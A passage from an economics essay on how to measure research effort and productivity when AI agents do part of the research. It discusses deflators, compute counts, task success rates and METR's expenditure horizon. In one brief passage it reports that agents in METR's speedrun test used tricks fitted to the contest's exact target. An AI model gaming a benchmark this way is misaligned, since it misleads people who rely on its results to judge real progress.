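| Model output at constant benchmark performance | −2.8 | 0.57 |

The last row may overstate how much more research a dollar of AI now buys. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that it is uncertain how benchmark scores relate to economic value, and that people often use a more powerful model than the task requires. They also suggest that AI's price may fall more slowly, or even rise, once buyers compare it with human wages instead of last year's models. That would shrink the error, which depends on the gap between the two growth rates.

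The share s is harder to estimate than the price, because laboratories don't publish it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If the rest was spent on computing and true effort includes all of it, even the slow fall in the price of raw computing produces an error of 0.19 log points a year (two-thirds of 0.29). Chan and colleagues propose that companies report computing as a percentage of their spending on AI research, and expect that percentage to rise as AI takes over more of the work. They consider such reporting highly feasible, since companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes. But the figure would cover computing for training and experiments as well as for AI services, so it would usually be larger than s.

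### When graduate pay falls

AI could also lower graduates' wages by competing with them for work. When research spending is divided by a lower wage, the same budget appears to hire more researchers, so measured effort rises and research productivity looks worse than it is.

How much worse depends on whether the laboratory's own staff become cheaper. The previous formula assumed that researchers' pay moves with the graduate wage that serves as the deflator. If it doesn't, and researchers' pay grows at a different rate, g_r, then effort on the people-and-AI index is overstated whenever this expression is positive:

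(1 − s) × g_r + s × g_p − g_w

The first two terms are the growth in the prices that the laboratory actually pays, and the last is the growth of the deflator.

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget of $100 million and spends $20 million of it on AI, whose price is constant. If average graduate pay falls by 10 percent that year, the laboratory's spending divided by that wage rises by 11 percent. But if the laboratory has not changed what it pays its own researchers, it has the same people and the same AI, so the whole increase is an error. If its output of ideas is also unchanged, its measured research productivity falls by 10 percent even though its work has not changed.

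If researchers' pay falls along with everyone else's, most of the rise in wage-deflated spending is real. The $80 million now hires 11 percent more people, and true effort rises about 9 percent. Wage-deflated spending overstates effort by only 2 percent, an error that arises because dividing by the lower wage treats AI as if it had become cheaper too.

A falling graduate wage may not cancel the error from cheaper AI. With a fifth of spending on AI, an AI price change of −0.9 and researchers' pay rising by 0.03, the expression above is positive only if graduate pay falls by more than 14 percent a year, so any smaller fall leaves effort understated. With the same price and pay changes in a field that spends 2 percent of its budget on AI, effort is overstated if graduate pay grows by less than 1.1 percent a year. An economist who applies one graduate wage to every field could therefore overstate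 research productivity at an AI company and understate it at a seed breeder in the same year.

### When labor's share of income falls

In the lab-equipment model, true effort is instead R, the quantity of goods used in research. AI has no separate price because the economy has only one good. Spending divided by wages can mismeasure effort here too, if wages stop keeping pace with A.

The derivation assumed that workers receive a constant share of output. Writing that share out shows what happens if it changes:

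α × w / A = α × labor's share × (K / Y)^(θ/(1−θ))

If labor's share falls from 65 to 55 percent of output and K/Y does not change, the wage falls behind A, which makes R/w rise too fast. Measured research productivity then falls by 15 percent, or 1.7 percent a year if the change is spread over ten years. But α is constant, so a unit of goods still yields as many ideas as before.

GDP per person doesn't have this problem. Replacing w with output per worker removes labor's share from the formula:

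α × (Y / L) / A = α × (K / Y)^(θ/(1−θ))

If everyone is a worker, as the model assumes, the wage equals GDP per person multiplied by labor's share of income. The two deflators therefore grow at the same rate while labor's share is constant, and their growth rates differ by the rate at which that share changes. This is why Bloom and colleagues could treat GDP per person as a valid substitute for the wage. If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, the two deflators will give different estimates of growth in research effort, and GDP per person will no longer be just a cross-check.

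Dividing by GDP per person does not remove every distortion. If θ is one-third, a data center boom that raised K/Y by 10 percent would raise measured research productivity by about 5 percent under either deflator. If labor's share falls because machines take over tasks, θ itself may rise, which changes the last factor in both formulas. The case for GDP per person is clearest when labor's share falls only because employers keep more of what workers produce.

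A gap between the two deflators is also weak evidence that labor's share has changed. In Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips, GDP per person grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster than male graduates' income for 43 years. Labor's share would have had to fall by two-fifths to explain this alone, far more than it did. Other changes also widened the gap. When more women take paid work, for example, GDP per person rises but male graduates' average income may not. And if the average graduate became less able, as Bloom and colleagues suspected, his income would have grown more slowly.

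### A test about population, not a measure of quantity

Defenders of the wage deflator can reply that wage-deflated spending was meant as a test of whether a constant population can sustain constant growth, not as an index of the quantity of research, so much of this criticism misses the point. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) criticizes Bloom and colleagues but describes their hypothesis in the same way.

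This is a good answer to the complaint about cheap AI. The laboratory whose AI work grew two and a half times had the same number of effective researchers as before, as did the industry in the OECD's example after its equipment quadrupled. If cheaper AI lets a constant number of effective researchers keep producing constant growth, the hypothesis about population is true, and a constant ratio is the correct result. The missing 0.19 log points matter when measuring how much research the laboratory did, or whether each idea now takes more work.

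The reply works less well when wages fall behind output. The hypothesis is true by construction in an economy that has a constant population, always spends 3 percent of its output on research, and grows at a constant rate. If labor's share of output then drops from 65 to 55 percent, R/w rises by 18 percent and measured research productivity falls by 15 percent, so the economist wrongly rejects the hypothesis. The same happens if competition from AI holds down graduate pay while output per person keeps growing.

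Dividing by GDP per person avoids the false rejection, because labor's share drops out of the count of effort as well:

R ÷ (Y / L) = L × research's share of output

In the example this stays constant, as it should. So GDP per person is the safer deflator for testing the claim about population when AI is changing what graduates earn.

Dividing by GDP per person does not, however, measure how much work people and AI did together. If GDP per person also grows by 0.03 a year, this method understates the growth of effort in the AI example by the same 0.19 log points. Measuring combined effort calls for a deflator that weights the price of each input by its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no ready-made index of this kind that suits AI research, where the price of computing falls fast and wages don't. They suggest that laboratories publish their total research spending along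 with a deflator they construct themselves.

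## Can computing stand in for research effort?

Because AI models run on arithmetic, an analyst could measure a laboratory's research effort by the number of arithmetic operations it performs in a year. This measure requires no wages or price indexes, so it seems to avoid the problem of choosing a deflator. But the count would combine very different uses of the same chips, and only one of these, running AI models that act as researchers, resembles hiring more people. Even for that use, an operation is not a stable unit of work, because a better model gets more done with each one.

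### Operations, spending and adjusted operations

"Compute" can mean the operations that chips perform, the money a laboratory spends on computing, or operations adjusted for better algorithms. Engineers count operations in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that links operations to money:

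cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization) × price of a chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume that most training reaches 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed, a fraction called utilization, and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. With those ranges, a training run of 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia's H800 chip could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. A dollar also buys fewer operations in experiments than in a large, carefully planned training run. They note that chips spend more time idle in experiments because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

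An analyst adjusts a count of operations for better algorithms by multiplying it by an index of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If a laboratory performed the same number of training operations in both years, its adjusted count would be 700 times as high in 2026.

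The adjustment is very uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, which would compound to almost 2,200-fold over seven years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) says that published estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude. There may be no single rate, because some improvements help more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

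### Training, experiments and agents

Researchers have already chosen the method by the time a company starts the final training run, which produces the model it releases. The run is therefore more like building a factory from finished plans than doing research. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly treat training compute as an input to a model's capabilities, not to the discovery of better algorithms. Analysts can leave final runs out of research effort if they measure idea output as algorithmic efficiency, but this is harder to justify if they measure it as the capability of new models, because a larger run can produce a better model without any new idea.

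Experimental compute is used for tests that come before a final run. Carollo and colleagues describe many small training runs that test new methods, with the successful methods then used in the large run. Chips used this way are like laboratory equipment: a researcher who has more of them can test more ideas, but they don't choose the methods or interpret the results.

Inference compute runs models that already exist. When one of these models designs an experiment or fixes a bug, it does work that a researcher would otherwise do, and more inference compute lets the laboratory run more copies of it. Tadepalli therefore counts only inference compute as a substitute for human researchers and leaves training and experimental compute out of his model.

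Much inference, however, is not research labor. AI companies also run models to serve customers and to write synthetic training data. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, uses inference to generate those attempts. A useful count therefore has to classify computing by purpose. Chan and colleagues propose that companies do this, with separate categories for evaluation, experiments, internal inference (such as coding and research agents), outside customers, and each of three stages of training.

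### How laboratories divide their computing

Companies rarely publish such a breakdown, so most of the evidence comes from outside estimates. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's analysis, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10 percent went to final training runs for models it released. Denain and Wu later made similar estimates for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

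| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The total for OpenAI comes from press reports on documents that it gave investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing. The $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years." Epoch AI assumed two years, so it added $2 billion to the training figure, for a total of $5 billion. If the cost were spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs would be about 8 percent.

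The largest final run was for GPT-4.5. On Epoch AI's high estimates of 100,000 chips, 165 days and $3 per chip-hour, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The 10 percent figure is therefore imprecise, but final runs very likely took less than half of the money.

The figures for the Chinese companies have weaknesses too. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. Z.ai's total covers only computing it bought from other companies, so final runs may be a smaller part of its full spending than the table shows.

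The remaining 90 percent at OpenAI includes experimental compute, synthetic data, basic research and models the company never released, and outsiders don't know how much went to each.

The division can also change within days. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. During the previous two and a half weeks, most of the Astra-class computing had gone to testing safety and security measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59.2 percent in the week after the restriction, while the computing allocated to other models rose 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decrease, so the total hardly changed, and an analyst who saw only the total would have missed the shift between models.

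### The 100-fold rise in computing for agents

The 100-fold rise in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute over the six months to July 2026 comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for a family of models. The announcement doesn't give the share itself. It must have started at or below 1 percent, since it can't exceed 100 percent, but it could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent. A count of total operations doesn't show how the share changed. If the total stayed constant while agents' share rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, the computing that does a researcher's work would grow 100-fold, but measured effort would stay the same.

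If total research compute was growing, the compute used for coding agents rose more than 100-fold. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If research compute grew at that rate, it rose about 1.7-fold in six months, and the compute used for coding agents rose about 170-fold.

Growth is smaller when measured in other units. OpenAI's announcement also reports that its agents' internal token use grew about 22-fold over the same six months. Part of the gap may be real, because a larger model performs more operations for each token. Part may arise because the token count seems to include staff outside research, whose use grew more slowly. OpenAI has separately reported that the median user's output tokens rose 56-fold in research but only 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026. Emberson's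 *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, which would be a 64-fold rise over six months. Measured growth in AI work at this one company over roughly half a year therefore ranges from 22-fold to perhaps 170-fold, depending on the unit and on whose use it covers.

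### Why operations can overstate the growth of effort

Few people would say that OpenAI's research effort grew by anything like those factors. Extra copies of a model can duplicate one another's work, as extra human teams do, and some work is too hard for any number of them. If research labor could simply be added up, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The same reasoning applies to many copies of a weak model.

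Waste is another possible cause. Idle chips raise spending without adding operations, while an agent that runs the same broken experiment fifty times raises both. The share of wasted work could easily rise when agents become cheap enough for researchers to leave them running unattended, and measured effort would then grow faster than actual effort. But some failed experiments are real research effort. Human researchers also spend much of their time on ideas that don't work, and a headcount includes that time.

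Shortages of other inputs probably matter most. If agents write code faster than the laboratory can test it, the laboratory needs more computing for experiments, and if they can't judge which results matter, it needs people who can. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, only some of which AI can do. If AI can do half of them, and the computing available to it rises from the equivalent of 10 times the human staff to 1,000 times, total research capacity rises by only about 36 percent with the values he uses. Even unlimited computing would raise capacity to only about six times what the people could achieve alone. These numbers depend on how easily one input can replace another, which economists are unsure about.

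The inputs are hard to separate in practice. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose to a record in August 2026 as use of coding agents grew. But OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025. Researchers may have run more experiments because of the agents, the additional compute, or both.

### Why operations can understate it

A count of operations doesn't show whether a model uses them more efficiently. If a laboratory runs the same chips for the same hours but switches to a model that needs half as many operations per task, its agents complete twice as many tasks while the count stays the same.

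Efficiency gains can come quickly. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models, rewrote the low-level code that runs OpenAI's models. This and related improvements cut the cost of serving the models by 20 percent, so the same budget now pays for 25 percent more output. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on a small model that drafts text for the main model to check, which made generating tokens over 15 percent more efficient.

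A better model can also complete tasks that its predecessor could not complete with any amount of computing. Tadepalli calls this a gain in capability, as distinct from a gain in efficiency, which is more output per unit of computing on tasks that AI could already do. An efficiency index misses gains in capability because it compares models on a fixed set of tasks. The 700-fold improvement since 2019 is also limited as a measure here because it reflects the computing needed to train a model of a given quality, whereas the amount of AI labor depends on how much research a trained model does per operation.

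Operations will probably overstate the growth of effort at a laboratory that goes from almost no agents to thousands, because much of the new computing will lack experiments to run or people to direct it. They will probably understate it at a laboratory that keeps the same chips but regularly upgrades its models.

### Hardware prices and task prices

The price of computing and the price of AI work moved in opposite directions in 2026. Carollo and colleagues report that data center construction drove up the prices of memory chips and other equipment. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model in its new family, performs as well as the older GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. It also quotes a customer for whom GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model, extracts information from documents with 98 percent of GPT-5.5's accuracy at one-eighteenth of the cost. OpenAI chose this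 example, which covers one customer and one kind of task, but it shows how far the price of a task can fall while hardware gets more expensive.

Suppose the price of a chip-hour rises 20 percent in a year and a better model halves the chip time each task needs. The price of a task then falls by 40 percent, since 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. A laboratory that spends the same amount on agents can afford 17 percent fewer chip-hours but completes 67 percent more tasks. Measured AI effort therefore falls if the analyst counts chip-hours but rises if they count tasks.

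If the price of a chip-hour rises faster than wages, wage-deflated spending (an AI budget divided by wages) overstates the growth of raw computing instead of understating it. But it still understates the growth of AI work as long as the price of a task keeps falling.

### The capital share of research spending

The percentage of research spending that goes to computing, which Chan and colleagues want companies to report, needs neither a count of operations nor a price index:

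capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Total spending includes labor, computing and all other costs. The capital share indicates automation but doesn't measure the amount of effort, so it can't be the denominator of research productivity. It could still show whether a headcount leaves out a growing part of the work.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the capital share can also rise for other reasons, including larger training runs, changes in the price of computing and wasteful use. Suppose a laboratory spends $40 million on staff and $60 million on computing, including $5 million for agents, so its capital share is 60 percent. If it spends another $30 million on agents at unchanged prices, it gets seven times as much AI labor and its capital share rises to 69 percent. The share would rise just as much if the laboratory spent the $30 million on a larger final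 training run, or if the price of computing rose by half and it kept using the same amount, but in both cases it would have no more AI labor than before.

Training budgets vary for reasons unrelated to automation. OpenAI historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A smaller training run lowers the capital share and could hide an increase in spending on agents that year.

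The capital share can also stay constant while automation advances. If the price of AI work falls by 90 percent and the laboratory still spends $5 million on agents, it gets ten times as much work from them, but its capital share remains 60 percent. Higher salaries can lower the share. If the laboratory doubles its researchers' pay to keep them from leaving, the share drops to 43 percent even though nobody's work has changed.

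Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with the breakdown of computing by use, which would distinguish spending on agents from spending on training. They also suggest comparing internal inference with inference for customers, because a company that is simply growing will probably increase both. But they expect companies to be more reluctant to share the breakdown than the capital share, because competitors would learn from it about a company's resources and research productivity.

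## Can AI work be counted in human hours or completed tasks?

Computing and spending measure what a laboratory puts into its AI, but hours are easier to compare with its headcount. An analyst can count either the hours that agents run or the hours that people would have needed to do the same tasks.

### Running time

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026 measures running time. One agent running around the clock provides three agent-workdays a day. OpenAI's research organization would come close to 3.1 if each member kept one agent running day and night, or three agents running during office hours.

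The ratio depends partly on who is in the organization. OpenAI includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and the ratio would probably be higher for those who run experiments. The data also miss some agent use. If OpenAI assumed eight-hour days for staff who worked ten, the true ratio would be 2.5.

These errors are small compared with the difference between an agent's hour and a person's, since an agent can spend much of its time on wasted or duplicated work. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, let agents work for up to five days on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Five days without a break is 15 eight-hour workdays. The best agent made training about 1.5 percent faster. Based on METR's estimates, a person would need about 24 hours, or three workdays, to do the same. Two older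 models found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements, so counting any of their running time as research effort would overstate their contribution.

Running time can also understate how much work an agent does. If an agent takes ten minutes to write a script that would take a person a full day, the laboratory records one forty-eighth of an agent-workday.

The same work takes fewer agent-workdays when models run faster. If new software doubles how fast a model generates text, agents that spend most of their time generating text finish the same tasks in about half as many agent-workdays. Measured research productivity then rises, although the agents did the same work. Switching to a larger, slower model has the opposite effect.

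### Success rates on delegated tasks

Counting tasks solves the problem of speed, because the time a person would need for a task doesn't depend on how fast the agent works. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimated human time | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
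|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

The human times are estimates. For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier," an AI agent that judged the outcomes of tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the percentages in the two reports can't be joined into one series.

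Leaving out uncertain outcomes can substantially distort the reported success rate. If agents clearly succeed at 30 of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 30, and have uncertain results on the other 40, counting only the clear outcomes gives a success rate of 50 percent. The true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent.

Some apparent successes also disappear when someone checks them. In the speedrun, the two weakest models METR tested logged improvements that were just random variation in training times. The two strongest models made real improvements, but some were tricks fitted to the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before the finish. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60 percent of one model's speedup and 50 percent of the other's was worth accepting.

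The November percentages cover only tasks that agents completed without help. In its September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. Counting only unaided successes would omit the assisted tasks, but giving agents full credit for them would ignore the work that people did.

### A task-equivalent formula

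A success rate isn't yet a quantity of work. To get one, an analyst needs the number of tasks, their length in human hours, and the human time spent on making the agents useful:

AI's net contribution = (completed tasks × human hours each) − human hours spent instructing, checking and repairing

Researchers' working hours already include the time they spend supervising agents. Subtracting that time from the value of the agents' tasks avoids counting it both as human effort and as part of the result.

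Suppose ten researchers work a total of 400 hours a week and delegate 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours. They spend 20 hours writing instructions, 30 hours checking results and 10 hours repairing damage. The table uses OpenAI's two success rates for tasks of this length.

| | 23% succeed | 46% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Human time the completed tasks would have taken | 69 hours | 138 hours |
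| Time spent instructing, checking and repairing | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Net contribution | 9 hours | 78 hours |

Doubling the success rate makes the net contribution almost nine times as large, because the researchers spend the same 60 hours either way. If fewer than 20 percent of the tasks succeeded, the agents would take up more human time than they saved.

At the higher rate, total effort is 478 hours, or 19.5 percent more than without agents. If the laboratory's idea output rises by 10 percent, its research productivity falls by 8 percent. If the agents ran for 3.1 hours per human hour, as at OpenAI, counting their running time would put total effort at 1,640 hours, and research productivity would fall by 73 percent.

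The formula can also include tasks that succeed with help. If 30 of the 54 failed tasks could succeed with an extra hour of a researcher's time each, they would add 90 hours of completed work and 30 hours of supervision, raising the net contribution from 78 to 138 hours. An analyst doing this calculation for a real laboratory would need to know how long interventions took, but OpenAI's September figure shows only that they happened.

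### Errors in estimated human time

Because the formula subtracts one large number from another, small errors in the estimate of human time become large errors in the result. The net contribution is 32 hours if the tasks in the example average two hours instead of three, and 124 hours if they average four. Both averages lie within OpenAI's two-to-four-hour range.

METR's study of the speedrun gives some idea of how well AI can estimate human time. METR had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 use the code, discussions and logs to estimate how many hours people had spent on each winning entry. METR then interviewed two leading contributors about six of their entries. They recalled spending about 140 hours in total, and the model's estimates were 37 percent lower. For one entry, the contributor remembered 40 hours of reading and experimenting, but the model estimated about seven because the final code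 change was small.

The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and little of that work appears in finished code. A classifier that reads an agent's whole session can detect more failures, but a person might have avoided the agent's failures or made different ones. In the example, correcting for a 37 percent error would reduce the estimate of completed work from 138 to 87 hours and the net contribution from 78 to 27 hours.

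Human time also depends on which person does the task. One contributor needed about 70 hours for his first speedrun record, mostly to learn the code and the rules. His last took about ten minutes, though he said this was not typical. The analyst also has to assume that the person works without AI. Otherwise a three-hour task counts as a half-hour task once researchers do it with an agent's help, and improvements in AI reduce its measured contribution.

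Researchers can time people on benchmark tasks, but Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models' success rates on those tasks don't carry over to real work. He compared estimates of the length of task, in human time, at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implied for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks using only tasks that a computer can grade, which excludes much of the mess of ordinary work. Some of the gap could have other causes, since researchers may give agents vague instructions or tasks that no one could complete. Even so, a benchmark is a poor source for the number of hours to enter in the formula. Benchmarks are not getting easier to build either, since the abilities most relevant to AI research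 are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents between March and October, so the rise in success rates may not be entirely due to better agents. At the August to October rates, agents would complete 52 percent of tasks if half were monitoring and half were serving code. If monitoring grew to 80 percent of tasks, they would complete 68 percent without getting better at either kind. Researchers who come to trust agents may instead hand over harder work, which would hide real improvement.

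The formula works better here than a success rate because it uses the number and length of completed tasks. Agents that take over monitoring people used to do add effort, even if the work was easy.

Human hours are a poor measure of tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do. In the speedrun, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, tried about 650 versions of its solution, most of them small changes to the same few settings. If a person would need half an hour to prepare and test each version, the agent's work counts as 325 hours. But a person would never have tried all 650 versions, and METR estimates that a person would take about 16 hours to achieve the final result, a 1 percent improvement. The total is 325 hours if each version counts as a task and 16 hours if the whole improvement counts as one, and the formula doesn't determine which is right.

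Valuing the result instead of the steps avoids this inflation, but measuring AI's effort by how much it improved the technology makes research productivity constant by construction, the mistake that Jorgenson and Griliches warned about. METR's estimate partly avoids this problem because it is based on the effort people put into earlier improvements, but it still wouldn't reflect a decline in the agents' productivity. An agent that used to need ten attempts for a 1 percent improvement and now needs 650 gets credit for 16 hours both times.

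The formula also leaves out the tasks that agents are never given. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Between January and August 2026, the output grew in every category, including technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that agents may lack the "taste" that parts of research require. When the analyst adds 78 hours of agents' work to 400 human hours, an hour of monitoring counts the same as an hour spent choosing the next project, even if the laboratory lacks good projects.

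### Old prices and new prices

Long before AI, economists had to measure work that had become cheap and plentiful, which they call an index-number problem. When the price of something collapses, people buy far more of it, and the measured growth in quantity depends on whether statisticians value it at the old price or the new one.

Suppose that in the first year, people at a laboratory spend 900 hours on general research and 100 hours checking logs, all at $100 an hour. In the second year, AI checks the logs at a cost of $1 for work that would take a person an hour. The laboratory buys 10,000 hours' worth of this checking, and people still do 900 hours of general research.

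| Prices used for both years | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: $100 for general research, $100 for checking | $100,000 | $1,090,000 | 10.9-fold |
| New: $100 for general research, $1 for checking | $90,100 | $100,000 | 11 percent |

If idea output rises by 50 percent, research productivity falls by 86 percent at old prices and rises by 35 percent at new prices.

Old prices give too large a figure because the laboratory would never have bought 10,000 hours of checking at $100 an hour. It bought only 100 hours at that price. New prices give too small a figure because those 100 hours were worth at least $100 each to the laboratory, and the work was no less useful once AI did it.

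The value of the extra hours lies somewhere between, and depends on how many the laboratory would have bought at each price along the way. It spent $10,000 on checking in both years. If it would also have spent $10,000 at every price between $100 and $1, and each extra hour is worth the highest price at which the laboratory would have bought it, then:

value of checking in year 2 = $10,000 + $10,000 × ln(100) ≈ $56,000

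Adding the $90,000 of general research gives $146,000, so effort grows by 46 percent and research productivity rises by about 3 percent. In practice, analysts can seldom do this calculation because it requires knowing how much a laboratory would have bought at prices it never faced.

The task-equivalent formula uses old prices, because it counts every hour of human work that AI replaces or imitates as a full human hour. Dividing AI spending by an hourly wage uses new prices. In the example, $10,000 of AI divided by $100 an hour is 100 hours, the same as before AI arrived. A comparison of OpenAI's agent costs with its researchers' pay has the same bias, though list prices may differ from what the agents cost OpenAI to run.

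The gap between the two valuations is probably wide for current agents. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task for much less than a person would cost or not do it at all. A laboratory may therefore spend little on agents that do a great deal of valuable work, which would make its AI spending a poor measure of how much they do.

The philosopher Toby Ord raises the possibility that agents' costs grow faster than the length of the tasks they can complete, which would make them less competitive with people even as they take on longer work. A count of completed tasks would not show this, because an eight-hour task counts as eight hours whether the agent used $5 of computing or $5,000.

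### Comparing people and agents by money spent

In a survey of ways to measure agents' abilities, METR (2026) explains that time is a natural measure of human effort, but that money works better for putting people and agents on the same scale. METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a given problem. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR proposed this measure partly because researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are hard to interpret.

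To find the horizon, METR needs to know how quickly people and AI each make progress as they spend more. METR used the interviews and the corrected AI estimates from the speedrun to estimate that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. This cost seemed to stay about the same as contestants cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half.

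To test agents, METR started six models from a record that was set in March 2026 and gave each up to about $10,000 for computing and model use. It then repeated every measurement that seemed to show progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300.

A horizon of $3,300 means that Opus 4.8 matched what people would have achieved for that amount, an improvement of about 1.3 percent. With the full $10,000, it reached about 1.5 percent, while people would have reached 4 percent at METR's estimated rate. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far made little difference to progress in the speedrun, where people had already put in an estimated $250,000 of labor. Developers have since released stronger models. METR also thought a more economical setup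 would have cut the agents' costs, since experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the total, but it doubted that this would change the horizons much.

The measure avoids several flaws of counting tasks. METR chose the problem, so researchers' delegation habits could not affect the result. GPT-5.5 got no credit for trying more versions. METR included the cost of experiments for the agents but ignored it for people, who had each spent only a few thousand dollars on computing.

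It does not escape the dependence on human prices. METR recalculated the horizons with other assumptions about what a 1 percent improvement costs when people make it:

| Human cost of a 1 percent improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed human cost tenfold lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest assumed cost the ranking of the two models reverses. METR still considers the horizon useful for comparing models, because an error in the human cost affects all of them. An analyst measuring how much effort AI adds can't rely on that reasoning, because the analyst is comparing AI with people.

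Unlike much research, the speedrun also has a single goal that is easy to measure. METR tested agents working alone, so the horizon doesn't include the time people spend supervising agents or the gains from people and agents working together. Other agents had contributed to the starting record, which probably left fewer easy improvements for the tested models to find.

The horizon marks the point at which an agent stops being better value than a person, so it isn't a quantity of effort either. METR describes a related figure that comes closer, the cost saving. A sensible laboratory would spend money on the agent until another dollar bought more progress from a person. The cost saving is what people would have charged for the progress made up to that point, minus what the agent cost. If an agent spends $500 on a 1 percent improvement before its progress slows, and people would have charged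 $2,500 for the same improvement, the saving is $2,000, or about 13 hours of human work at $150 an hour. This calculation resembles the task-equivalent formula, but it subtracts the cost of the agent instead of the cost of supervising it, and a full account would subtract both.

Both of METR's figures depend on agents running out of improvements sooner than people do. If agents become more cost-effective than people at every budget, the two curves never cross, so there is no expenditure horizon. For that case, METR suggests measuring agents the way it now measures people, by the spending needed for each further 1 percent of improvement.

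## Do reported speed-ups show how much effort AI adds?

METR's horizon compares agents with people, so it leaves out what the two achieve together. An analyst can try to include this by finding out how much faster people work with AI and multiplying headcount by the answer:

effective researchers = headcount × speed-up

The speed-up is the time the work would take without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If 100 researchers work twice as fast, the laboratory has 200 effective researchers, so AI has added the effort of another 100. This method works without a price for AI or a count of completed tasks, but it needs a believable speed-up for research as a whole, which most published figures do not measure.

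### Timing people with and without AI

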